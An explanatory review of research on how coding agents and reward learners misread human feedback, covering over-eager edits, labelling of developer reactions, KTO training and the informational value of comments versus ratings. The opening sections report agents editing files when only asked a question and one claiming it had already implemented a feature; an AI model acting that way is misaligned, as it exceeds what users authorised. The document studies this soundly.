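In one session, the user asked how feasible a feature would be, and DeepSeek V4 Pro replied that the feature was fully feasible and that it had already implemented it. In another, the user asked for a better way to handle software builds. Kimi K3 noted in its reasoning that "this is a question, but it might be inviting a solution", deliberated at length about the design, and then edited the file without asking the user whether they wanted an answer or a change.

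A human annotator checked ten of the judge's verdicts and disagreed with three, in which the agent had changed only comments, Markdown files or a context document, not the program's behaviour. After weighting the sample to represent all 300 sessions, Lim and Neo put the judge's precision at 0.55, so perhaps only about half of the flagged sessions involved a change to the program itself. They kept the stricter count because their definition covers any edited file. Ten verdicts are too few to estimate that proportion precisely, but 31% is best understood as the rate at which Kimi K3 changed any file at all.

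The scenario also allowed questions that many developers would mean as requests, such as whether there was a better way to implement a feature. The test counts every edit as a mistake because the simulated user wanted none, but the agent could not have known that. The original developers had let an agent write all their code, so acting on such a question may have been a better guess in their sessions than elsewhere.

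Still, the three models faced the same sessions and differed by a factor of five, so the ambiguity of the questions can't explain everything. Lim and Neo note that Moonshot AI, which develops Kimi K3, has reported that the model can be too proactive when a user's intent is ambiguous. Its training on long tasks is a suspected cause.

Agents seem to show more restraint when someone clearly asks for a change. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) reports that about 11% of the code in an average agent's patch was unnecessary, close to the figure for human developers' patches for the same problems. Users can still find the extra work annoying. One participant in *Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025), a study of developers working with an agent, had to reject a change and tell the agent to make only the one he had asked for.

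### How common such questions are

For *SWE-chat* (2026), Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Lim and Neo took their 100 sessions from an earlier release of this collection. The most common specific purpose of a prompt was to understand existing code (18.2%), compared with 12.1% for creating new code, so an agent that tends to treat questions as requests has many opportunities to do so. These labels are approximate because a language model assigned them from each prompt without seeing the rest of the conversation, which would help to tell a question from a request.

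Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns, while users pushed back after about 46% of prompts. Pushback includes bug reports and corrections that supply new information, so not all of it reflects misreading. Still, the gap suggests that agents leave users to sort out most misunderstandings afterwards.

Baumann and colleagues conclude that users often redirect an agent after it has finished a plan and before it changes any code. Leaving Claude Code's planning mode accounted for only 0.1% of the agents' actions overall, but it was the last action in 14.7% of the turns that users interrupted. If this conclusion is right, a pause between discussing a change and making it gives users a useful chance to object.

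### Agents that talk when they should act

The opposite error is to reply to a request without acting on it, like answering only "yes" to the y-axis comment. Anthropic's prompting guide for its Claude 4 models (2025) warns that a user who asks Claude to suggest some changes may get only suggestions, even if she wanted Claude to make them. The guide includes one sample prompt that makes Claude act by default and another that makes it hold back, so developers can choose which error they would rather risk.

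The Qwen Team, which develops Alibaba's Qwen models, also found examples in the conversations it analysed for *The Verification Horizon*. One developer wrote "Do NOT wait for me", and another complained that the assistant stopped after every sentence. But a third told it "Don't rush to modify the code; we're discussing the approach right now." Instructing the assistant always to act or always to wait would frustrate at least one of them.

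No one seems to have measured a rate for this error comparable to Lim and Neo's. The Qwen Team's labels give a rough idea of how common both errors are. Of the reactions in which a developer was dissatisfied, 6.3% were mainly complaints that the assistant had done too much, and 4.9% were mainly complaints that it was inefficient, which includes slowness and wordiness as well as needless waiting. Both figures are probably too low because each complaint got only one label, and bugs, misunderstandings and omissions took priority.

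### Labelling what developers meant

The Qwen Team trained a model on 125,528 conversations between the company's senior software engineers and a coding assistant. Before training, the team had to decide what each reaction meant. A Qwen model labelled 535,737 exchanges by what each message revealed about the engineer's opinion of the assistant's previous work.

The polarity label records whether the developer approved, disapproved or gave no judgement. Another label records whether the judgement was explicit or only implied by behaviour, such as restating a request. The fairness label records whether the labelling model thought the judgement was deserved. For example, a developer scolded the assistant for failing to read a file that another program had locked. His message was negative but unfair, and the team recommends giving such cases less weight or discarding them.

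Praise can be unfair too. One developer read only the first line of a function and approved it, though the function would never stop calling itself. The team's instructions exclude this kind of approval from the good examples. Excluding it could prevent some of the harm that Kongsilp found when customers thanked an agent for failed work, but only if the labelling model detects the failure. The model labelled 98.9% of the developers' evaluations as fair, but its input didn't include the assistant's full tool output, so it may have missed some of the faults that the developers missed.

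The instructions to the labelling model include several mistakes to avoid:

| Situation and comment | Mistaken label | Intended label |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant asked for the Node version. "Node 20 is installed. How do I get into iOS?" | Positive | Neutral |
| The assistant finished one test. "Okay, next let's test Scenario B." | Positive | Neutral |
| The assistant built what the user requested. "Change 'remember me' to auto-login." | Negative | Neutral |
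| The assistant put unwanted text before some data. "What does the timeout field in this JSON mean?" | Negative | Neutral |
| The assistant wrote a query without an index. "Did you forget to add the index?" | Neutral | Negative |

In the first two rows, the mistake would be a false accept. In the third, the developer has changed his own mind, so a negative label would record a complaint he never made about work that did exactly what he had asked. In the fourth, the labelling model can detect a real fault in the assistant's answer, but the developer hasn't mentioned it, and polarity should record only what he expressed.

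The rule behind the last row seems too strict. The team treats "Did you forget…?" and "Shouldn't this be…?" as complaints because, in its view, the speaker already knows the answer. But a developer who can't find the index may not know whether it is missing. If it exists in another file, her question is reasonable, and the rule wrongly treats it as a complaint.

A comment can also find fault without asking for a change. In one of Lim and Neo's sessions, the user asked Kimi K3, "wouldn't that re-execute the create-task node and spawn a duplicate task?" Kimi K3 agreed, edited three files and added a change the user hadn't mentioned. Under the Qwen Team's rule, this question would probably count as a complaint, while Lim and Neo treat it as a question that didn't authorize any edits. Both can be right, since a developer can point out a fault and still want to discuss the fix first.

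The Qwen Team's labels record the evaluation but have no field for the request. "Do it" counts as positive because the developer accepts a plan, but it is also an order to carry out the plan. "Change 'remember me' to auto-login" is an order with no evaluation. A system that chose its next action by polarity alone would treat these two comments differently, although the developer wants an edit in both cases.

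### What the training achieved

Of the reactions after the opening request, 76.6% were labelled neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. The labelling model was told to choose neutral when in doubt, so some reactions labelled neutral probably contain judgements it couldn't interpret with confidence.

The team then trained a model with a variant of Kahneman–Tversky optimization, a method that learns from single answers labelled good or bad and doesn't need pairs like those in DPO. Let $S$ be everything the assistant wrote in response to one request, and let $r(S) = \log\rho(S)$, where $\rho$ is the same ratio of probabilities as in DPO. Leaving out two constant weights, the loss is

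$$\ell(S) = \begin{cases} -\sigma\big(\beta\,(r(S) - z)\big) & \text{if the developer approved,}\\ -\sigma\big(-\beta\,(r(S) - z)\big) & \text{if the developer disapproved,}\end{cases}$$

where $z$ is a running average of $r$, and $\sigma$ and $\beta$ have the same roles as in DPO. Training makes approved responses more probable and disapproved ones less probable. Neutral responses get ordinary fine-tuning.

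The loss treats each response as a unit. If "Did you forget to add the index?" gets a negative label, training makes the whole response less likely, including a query that was otherwise correct. Wrongly giving the auto-login comment a negative label makes a response with no faults less likely.

Even so, the trained model completed more tasks than one that had ordinary fine-tuning on the same conversations. Its score rose from 54.2% to 59.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, and from 14.8% to 28.1% on Aone-bench. Giving less weight in ordinary fine-tuning to responses that developers disliked was less reliable. Across three tests, a slight reduction raised the average score from 41.8% to 44.4%, but leaving those responses out lowered it to 37.2%, evidently because they still contained a lot of useful work.

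The largest gain, on Aone-bench, is the hardest to verify because that benchmark is internal to the company. The paper's introduction calls all five benchmarks internal, but the results section describes only Aone-bench that way, and SWE-bench Verified is public. The team also compared the best checkpoint from each training method, which can make differences look larger than they are.

These benchmarks mostly measure whether the model completes tasks. Every problem in SWE-bench Verified calls for a code change, so a model that responds to every question with an edit would not score lower for it. The results show that developers' reactions contain a useful training signal, but not whether the trained model learned to recognize when a developer only wants an answer. Running Lim and Neo's question scenario before and after training would test that.

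### Rewards that are really requests

People also use numerical feedback, such as a thumbs up, to ask for things, so it can be misread even though it has no grammar.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (2006), Thomaz and Breazeal had people train a simulated robot by giving it rewards. The robot used reinforcement learning, trying actions and adjusting its behaviour to collect as much reward as possible. Each reward counted as a grade for what the robot had just done. People did use rewards that way, but they also used them to encourage what they wanted the robot to do next. If the robot has just put a spoon in the wrong place and turns towards a bowl, and its teacher presses the reward button to mean "yes, the bowl", the robot may learn to put spoons in the wrong place. When Thomaz and Breazeal gave people a separate way to guide the robot's next action, it learned significantly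 better on several measures.

Rewards meant as guidance can also teach a learner to go in circles. Imagine a robot two steps from its charger, with a teacher who gives it 1 point for each step closer and takes away half a point for each step back. To the teacher, these numbers mean "this way" and "not that way". If the robot values each later reward at 95% of the one before, going straight to the charger is worth 1 + 0.95 = 1.95 points. Stepping forwards and backwards forever is worth

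$$\frac{1 - 0.5 \times 0.95}{1 - 0.95^2} \approx 5.4$$

points, so a robot that maximizes its reward never reaches the charger. If the teacher took away a full point for each step back, the loop would be worth only about 0.5, and the robot would go straight there.

A teacher who expected the robot to maximize points would avoid rewards that let it gain points by repeating a loop of actions. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), Ho and colleagues tested whether people teach this way. Across three sets of experiments, people strongly tended to use rewards to communicate what they wanted, as if the learner would work out their intention, rather than as points for it to maximize.

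The same behaviour can also earn different feedback at different times. MacGlashan and colleagues showed in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) that people's feedback on an action depends on how the learner currently behaves. They proposed treating it as an estimate of the action's advantage,

$$A(s, a) = Q(s, a) - V(s),$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the total reward the learner can expect if it takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and then continues as usual, and $V(s)$ is what it can expect if it behaves as usual from the start. The advantage is positive when the action improves on the learner's current habits.

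Suppose a user wants 200-word emails from a model that usually writes 600 words. She gives a 300-word email a thumbs up because it is a clear improvement. Once the model writes 300 words every time, the same email may get a thumbs down. If both ratings are treated as fixed grades, the user will seem inconsistent, or 300 words will seem mediocre, when she wanted shorter emails both times. If she had written "better, but still too long" about the first email, her feedback would have included both her approval and her request.

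## How often text feedback is misread, compared with ratings and preference labels

A user who wants shorter emails can type "too long" or press a thumbs-down button, and a model can learn the wrong thing from either. No study seems to have measured how often models misread each kind of feedback when the same people judge the same answers. Published figures measure different things, such as how many complaints a model finds in chat logs or how often two raters prefer the same answer, so nobody can directly compare the error rates.

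### What counts as an error

Most errors with text feedback arise when a person or program interprets the comment, while scalar labels usually go wrong earlier, when someone chooses the label.

| Feedback | Error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Missing it | A model takes "shorter" for the start of a new task |
| Text | Wrong polarity | It counts sarcasm as praise |
| Text | Wrong type | It takes a question for an order |
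| Text | Wrong target | It changes the greeting when the user disliked the last line |
| Text | Wrong scope | It shortens letters to friends after a complaint about a work email |
| Label | Disagreement | One rater prefers the brief answer, another the thorough one |
| Label | Careless click | A rater in a hurry picks an answer without reading both |
| Label | Bias | Raters favour the longer answer whatever it contains |

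When two raters disagree, both may be reporting their tastes accurately. But a developer who wants one ranking for everyone has to treat one of them as wrong.

*Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) lists two well-known biases in preference labels, one toward longer answers and one toward whichever answer the rater sees first. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) says that comparisons are easier to give than ratings and more consistent, partly because a rating depends on what the rater happens to compare the answer with.

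### Experiments that come close to a comparison

In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) paired 208 people for a game in which one player steered a robot around a screen to collect coloured shapes worth between −10 and 10 points each. Only the other player, the teacher, could see the values. After each round the teacher sent chat messages. Some evaluated the whole round, much as a rating would ("Not a good move"). Others described what was valuable ("I think Yellow is bad") or said what the robot should have done ("Top left would have been better").

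The researchers then built programs to take the place of the first player. One type of program turns each message into a number $\zeta$ for how positive it is and a list $f$ of the features it concerns. It then looks for values $w$ that fit

$$\zeta \approx f \cdot w.$$

$f$ covers everything the robot has just collected if the message is an evaluation, but only the colour or shape the teacher named if it is a description. Suppose the robot collects four pink shapes and a yellow one, and the program misclassifies "Yellow is bad" as an evaluation. It then assigns most of the negative feedback to pink. A simple classifier sorted messages into the three kinds with an F1 score of 0.86, where 1 is perfect, so such mistakes were fairly uncommon.

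The program that did best with live teachers earned 58% of the available points when it learned only from descriptions, 50% when it learned only from evaluations, and 32% when it learned only from instructions. This suggests that a comment about what is wrong can teach more than praise or blame, even when a crude program interprets it. However, the evaluations were also sentences, and no teachers gave numerical ratings. Another program, a small neural network, misread negative descriptions because teachers had rarely written any. That is worrying for anyone who wants to learn from corrections, since many corrections are negative descriptions.

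A later comparison, *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025), does include ratings and preference labels. But its "descriptive" feedback consists of a situation and an action with a number attached, so it doesn't test ordinary language either.

In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to judge pairs of answers using HelpSteer3, a dataset of people's choices between such pairs and their written reasons. Some models were rewarded only for choosing the same answer as the human, and others were also rewarded for giving similar reasons. After about 70 training steps, the second group became more accurate than the first and stayed ahead. The written reasons therefore added something useful to the preference labels, but the experiment doesn't show how text performs alone, because both groups had the labels.

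The same researchers found that models often choose the right answer for the wrong reason. When the models agreed with the human choice, Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasons were flawed 26% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 34% of the time. In one example, a model preferred the right answer about the French Revolution because it was better structured, whereas the human critic preferred it because the other answer had the history wrong. The percentages are approximate because another model compared the reasons, and the researchers checked its comparisons on only 49 examples. Still, they illustrate why labels can look more reliable than text, since two judges who agree on a label may disagree completely about what was wrong, and only their comments would show this.

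Saito and colleagues' study of dissatisfied ChatGPT users includes both the marks that users put on bad answers and the messages the same users wrote next. Of 824 messages, 17.8% followed a marked answer. GPT-5.1 scored 25.9% at identifying these messages, measured by the area under the precision–recall curve, where random guessing scores 17.8% and a perfect ranking scores 100%. When it also saw the answer that the user was responding to, its score fell to 19.9%, apparently because it mistook harmless changes of topic for signs of dissatisfaction. A small model that the researchers fine-tuned for the task scored 33.1%.

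These scores can't be converted into a misreading rate, because a dissatisfied user may carry on without mentioning it. Even a perfect reader of the next message might then miss dissatisfaction that a label records. Other messages are recognizable as complaints only in context. One user asked for an Instagram bio for a watch shop, disliked the result and wrote "SHORTER", which on its own could be a neutral instruction.

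A proper comparison would have users rate an answer, comment on it, and then explain what they meant and where their feedback should apply. Researchers could then score both the rating and the interpretation of the comment against that explanation.

### How much feedback models miss

Liu and colleagues give the most detailed figures for finding feedback in ordinary chats. They labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations, and two of them independently labelled about half of these to measure agreement. Their kappa was 0.74 for sorting messages into positive, negative and no feedback, slightly higher than the 0.70 for the simpler question of whether a message contained feedback.

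The researchers then gave GPT-4o-mini the same task. It found 36% of the feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged were feedback. An older prompt from Don-Yehiya and colleagues found 27%.

In their results, GPT-4o-mini was right 42% of the time about whether a message was feedback, but 55% of the time when it also had to say whether the feedback was positive or negative. These figures can't both come from the same messages. A model that correctly labels a message as negative feedback has also correctly recognized it as feedback, so its accuracy on the simpler question has to be at least as high.

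The detailed results suggest that the two figures come from different sets of messages. In the first set, 67% of the messages contain feedback, while the averages published for the second set are possible only if about 25% do. That would explain part of the gap, because in the first set the model was right on 53% of the messages without feedback and only 36% of those with it.

In the first table, the model missed 64% of the feedback. In the second, it missed 42% of the complaints, and 70% of the messages it labelled as complaints were something else. Of the messages it labelled as praise, 74% were not praise, which makes them false accepts. It did better on short excerpts that were supposed to end in feedback, where it missed 31%. Liu and colleagues also report 100% precision on these excerpts, but any model would score 100% if every message it was tested on contained feedback.

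GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, and no newer model seems to have a published score on these conversations. The closest recent figures come from *Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human–LLM Dialogue* (Wang, Zhu and Ning, 2026), which tested whether models notice that a new request clashes with an earlier one. In one example, a user plans a trip with his wife and children, then asks for a wine-pairing dinner and a late-night jazz show. He may have forgotten the children or arranged a babysitter.

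When asked to classify such messages, 16 models recognized an average of 25% of the conflicts. Kimi K2.6 did best with 53%, Claude Opus 4.8 recognized 40% and GPT-5.5 recognized 12%. The models often mistook the new request for an ordinary continuation. When they replied to the user instead of classifying the message, they noticed the conflict an average of 20% of the time. The test set was small. An open complaint is probably much easier to recognize than an unspoken conflict, so these models may do far better than GPT-4o-mini on Liu and colleagues' task, but these results are no reason to expect them to catch subtle feedback reliably.

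### Does the content of a complaint help?

Even a correctly identified comment may not improve a model. Liu and colleagues tested this by collecting answers that users had complained about and having GPT-4o-mini write two sets of new ones. They gave it only the original request for one set, and added the first answer and the complaint for the other. They then fine-tuned two older models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on each set. They also tried Kahneman–Tversky optimization, which used only whether the users' feedback was positive or negative.

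The table gives the results for conversations from the WildChat collection. MT-Bench consists of short questions, while WildBench has longer and harder ones. Higher scores are better on both.

| Training | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Polarity only | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
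| New answers where users complained, complaint hidden | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| New answers where users complained, complaint shown | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Showing GPT-4o-mini the complaint raised both models' scores on MT-Bench but lowered them on WildBench. The new answers came from a stronger model, which makes the comparison with polarity less informative. Mistral got most of its improvement even from answers to random requests, which involved no feedback.

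Some of the losses on WildBench may occur because a complaint applies only to the user who made it. On WildChat, a reward model (a model that scores answers) scored the new answer written using the complaint above the other new answer in 44% of cases when it was given the complaint, but in only 9% when it was given just the original request. An answer rewritten for a user who wanted less detail may be worse for the next person who asks the same question. Liu and colleagues also suggest that training on unspoken wishes may make a model follow clear instructions less closely.

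Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend dispute the conclusion that such feedback is too noisy to be useful. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, they planted errors in good answers to 500 difficult requests, most of them about code, mathematics or logic. For example, they deleted a safety condition from a database command or swapped a cause and its effect. A model then tried to improve each answer, with or without feedback. The table gives the percentage of errors it fixed.

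| Feedback | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3 | 49.2 |
| Says only that the answer is wrong | 89.7 | 59.5 |
| Names the problem | 92.8 | 65.9 |
| Says how to fix it | 95.6 | 80.8 |

The paper's main text gives lower figures for Qwen3-8B than the table does (42.7% without feedback and 77.9% with full feedback), but the table's figures match the 32-point gain that the paper reports elsewhere. The researchers tested the two middle kinds of feedback on a smaller sample.

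This experiment is perhaps the closest to a direct comparison of text with a scalar label, because "Nope" gives a model about as much information as a thumbs down. For Qwen3-8B, the bare verdict added 10 points and the full correction added 32. But the experiment measures how useful feedback is when it is accurate and clearly targeted. The model that planted the errors also wrote the comments, so they were accurate, and only the answer in question had to change. Nobody had to find the comment in a conversation or work out where else it applied.

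The same study also used 1,000 pieces of feedback from real chats. Its filter for comments that should apply to everyone, which would reject the vegan pasta remark, accepted 47.9% of them. A human reviewer checked 165 of the filter's decisions and judged 86% right and 7% wrong. The rest were outside the reviewer's expertise. The 7% is one of the few error rates for scope, but it covers only which people a comment applies to and depends on one reviewer's view of what other users would want.

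Gemini 3 Flash resolved 89% of the complaints with the selected comments and 70% without them, while Qwen3-8B went from 26% without the comments to 53% with them. But Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger model, usually preferred the revisions written without feedback when it compared whole answers in pairs.

To check whether the judge was wrong, the researchers looked only at cases in which the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem and the one made without it hadn't. On real data, the judge preferred the corrected answer in 34% of 215 cases for Gemini 3 Flash and 54% of 274 cases for Qwen3-8B. On planted errors, the figures were 55% and 81%. The revisions made without feedback contained more stylistic changes, which the researchers argue swayed the judge. They also found that a model is worse at judging corrections to errors it can't fix itself.

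### What the dispute settles

The 34% and 54% figures are weaker evidence than they seem. For real chats, another model decided whether each revision had fixed the problem, and its decisions agreed only weakly with a human's (kappa 0.24). Some of the "corrected" answers may not have been better, and the judge may have been right to reject them. On planted errors the kappa was 0.81, so the 55% and 81% figures are more trustworthy.

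A judge that fails to prefer the corrected answer in 45% of decisive cases can't be used to show that feedback is useless, which undermines part of the case against feedback. Such a judge also produces poor preference labels, so a developer who replaces human comments with a model's choices may be replacing one kind of error with another.

The experiments with planted errors show fairly convincingly that an accurate comment helps a model revise the answer it's about, but not that training on such comments improves later answers. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend expect it would, but they didn't train a model. The losses on WildBench could come from a biased judge, from training on comments that suited only one user, or both. One way to find out would be to repeat the training with only the comments that apply to everyone and then test the models on problems with known answers.

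### How often raters agree

Preference labels have a longer record. In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues describe training InstructGPT on rankings from paid labellers. The labellers who supplied the training data agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, and a separate group agreed on about 77%. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng and colleagues report that human judges agreed 81% of the time if ties didn't count and 63% if they did, so an agreement rate is hard to interpret without knowing how ties were treated.

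If two raters would agree half the time by chance, the 73% agreement among InstructGPT's labellers corresponds to a kappa of 0.46. Liu and colleagues report a higher kappa for text, 0.60 to 0.74, but that doesn't mean text feedback is more reliable, because the tasks were different. InstructGPT's labellers judged which answer was better, while Liu and colleagues judged what a user had said about an answer. For example, two people can agree that "too long" is a complaint about an email but disagree about whether the email was too long.

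An average agreement rate also hides differences between items. *CleanRM* (2026), which proposes a way to learn from noisy labels, points out that raters tend to agree when one answer breaks an explicit instruction. Their labels vary more when one answer is more practical and the other more sympathetic, because people can reasonably prefer either.

Disagreement among raters can be useful information, because a close vote probably means the answers are about equally good, which one rater's label can't show. The MultiPref dataset has four annotations for each comparison. *ResponseRank* (2025) used the agreement among them as a sign of how strong each preference was, which raised a reward model's score on a separate benchmark by 3 points over standard training.

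### How much information survives the errors

A comment can be easier to misread than a label and still teach more, because it distinguishes more possibilities. Suppose there are $n$ equally likely messages, the reader gets the right one with probability $p$, and its errors spread evenly over the others. The information that gets through, in bits, is

$$I = \log_2 n + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2\frac{1-p}{n-1}.$$

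A perfect binary label has $n = 2$ and carries 1 bit. Suppose instead that it is wrong 27% of the time. Then

$$I = 1 + 0.73\log_2 0.73 + 0.27\log_2 0.27 \approx 0.16.$$

Now suppose a comment names one of eight possible faults in an email, such as its length, its greeting or an emoji, and that the reader identifies the right fault only 60% of the time. Then

$$I = 3 + 0.6\log_2 0.6 + 0.4\log_2\frac{0.4}{7} \approx 0.91.$$

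With these invented numbers, the comment carries almost six times as much information as the label, although the reader misreads it more often. The reader could misread about 70% of comments and still get as much information from them as from labels.

Preference labels also take effort to produce. *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (2024) notes that a person has to watch two robot movements to compare them but can comment on just one.

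The 27% in this example is how often InstructGPT's training labellers disagreed with each other, not how often they were wrong. If each comparison has a right answer and two raters make independent mistakes with probability $e$, they agree with probability $(1-e)^2 + e^2$. For agreement of 73%, $e$ is about 16%. A label with that error rate carries 0.36 bits, so the comment carries about two and a half times as much information as the label, rather than almost six times.

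### Why the calculation flatters text

The two results measure different things, since the label's 0.16 bits are about which answer is better and the comment's 0.91 bits are about which fault bothered the user. A developer who only needs to choose between two finished answers may have little use for the comment's extra detail.

The assumption that all eight faults are equally likely also favours the comment. If half of all complaints were about length and the rest were spread evenly over the other seven faults, even a perfectly understood comment would carry 2.4 bits instead of 3.

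The most important assumption is that errors are random. If 25 raters independently compare the same two answers and each is wrong 27% of the time, the majority will be wrong in less than 1% of cases. With 101 raters, the chance is less than one in a million. Random misreadings of comments would cancel out in the same way, because the fault the commenter meant would come up far more often than any other.

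Scope errors, by contrast, persist as feedback accumulates. Suppose a user wants short work emails but long letters to friends, and her memory software records every "too long" as a wish for short writing in general. After 25 complaints about work emails, the software has 25 matching notes that make the wrong rule look better supported, and her letters are still too short. The errors measured earlier in stored notes and formal letters look systematic in this way, because memory software tended to drop the same kinds of limits and models tended to apply preferences too widely rather than too narrowly.

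This kind of error can leave the formula's result unchanged. If a reader always takes "this email" to mean "all writing" and vice versa, the full 1 bit of information still gets through, because anyone who knew about the swap could reverse it. But a model trained on the readings doesn't correct for the swap, so it learns the wrong scope every time.

Labels have systematic errors too. Showing the two answers in random order averages out position bias, but collecting more labels from people who favour long answers will make a model more consistently wordy. A label also doesn't specify which situations it applies to, so a thumbs down on a long work email could teach a model to write short letters as well.

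Labels have an advantage here only if people give them in enough different situations. If the user also rates her letters, and likes the long ones, those ratings are evidence against a general rule of brevity. If 27% of labels are wrong, the majority of 25 independent labels on letters would be right more than 99% of the time. Comments can provide the same protection if the software treats its reading of "too long" as a guess and revises it based on her reactions to later letters.
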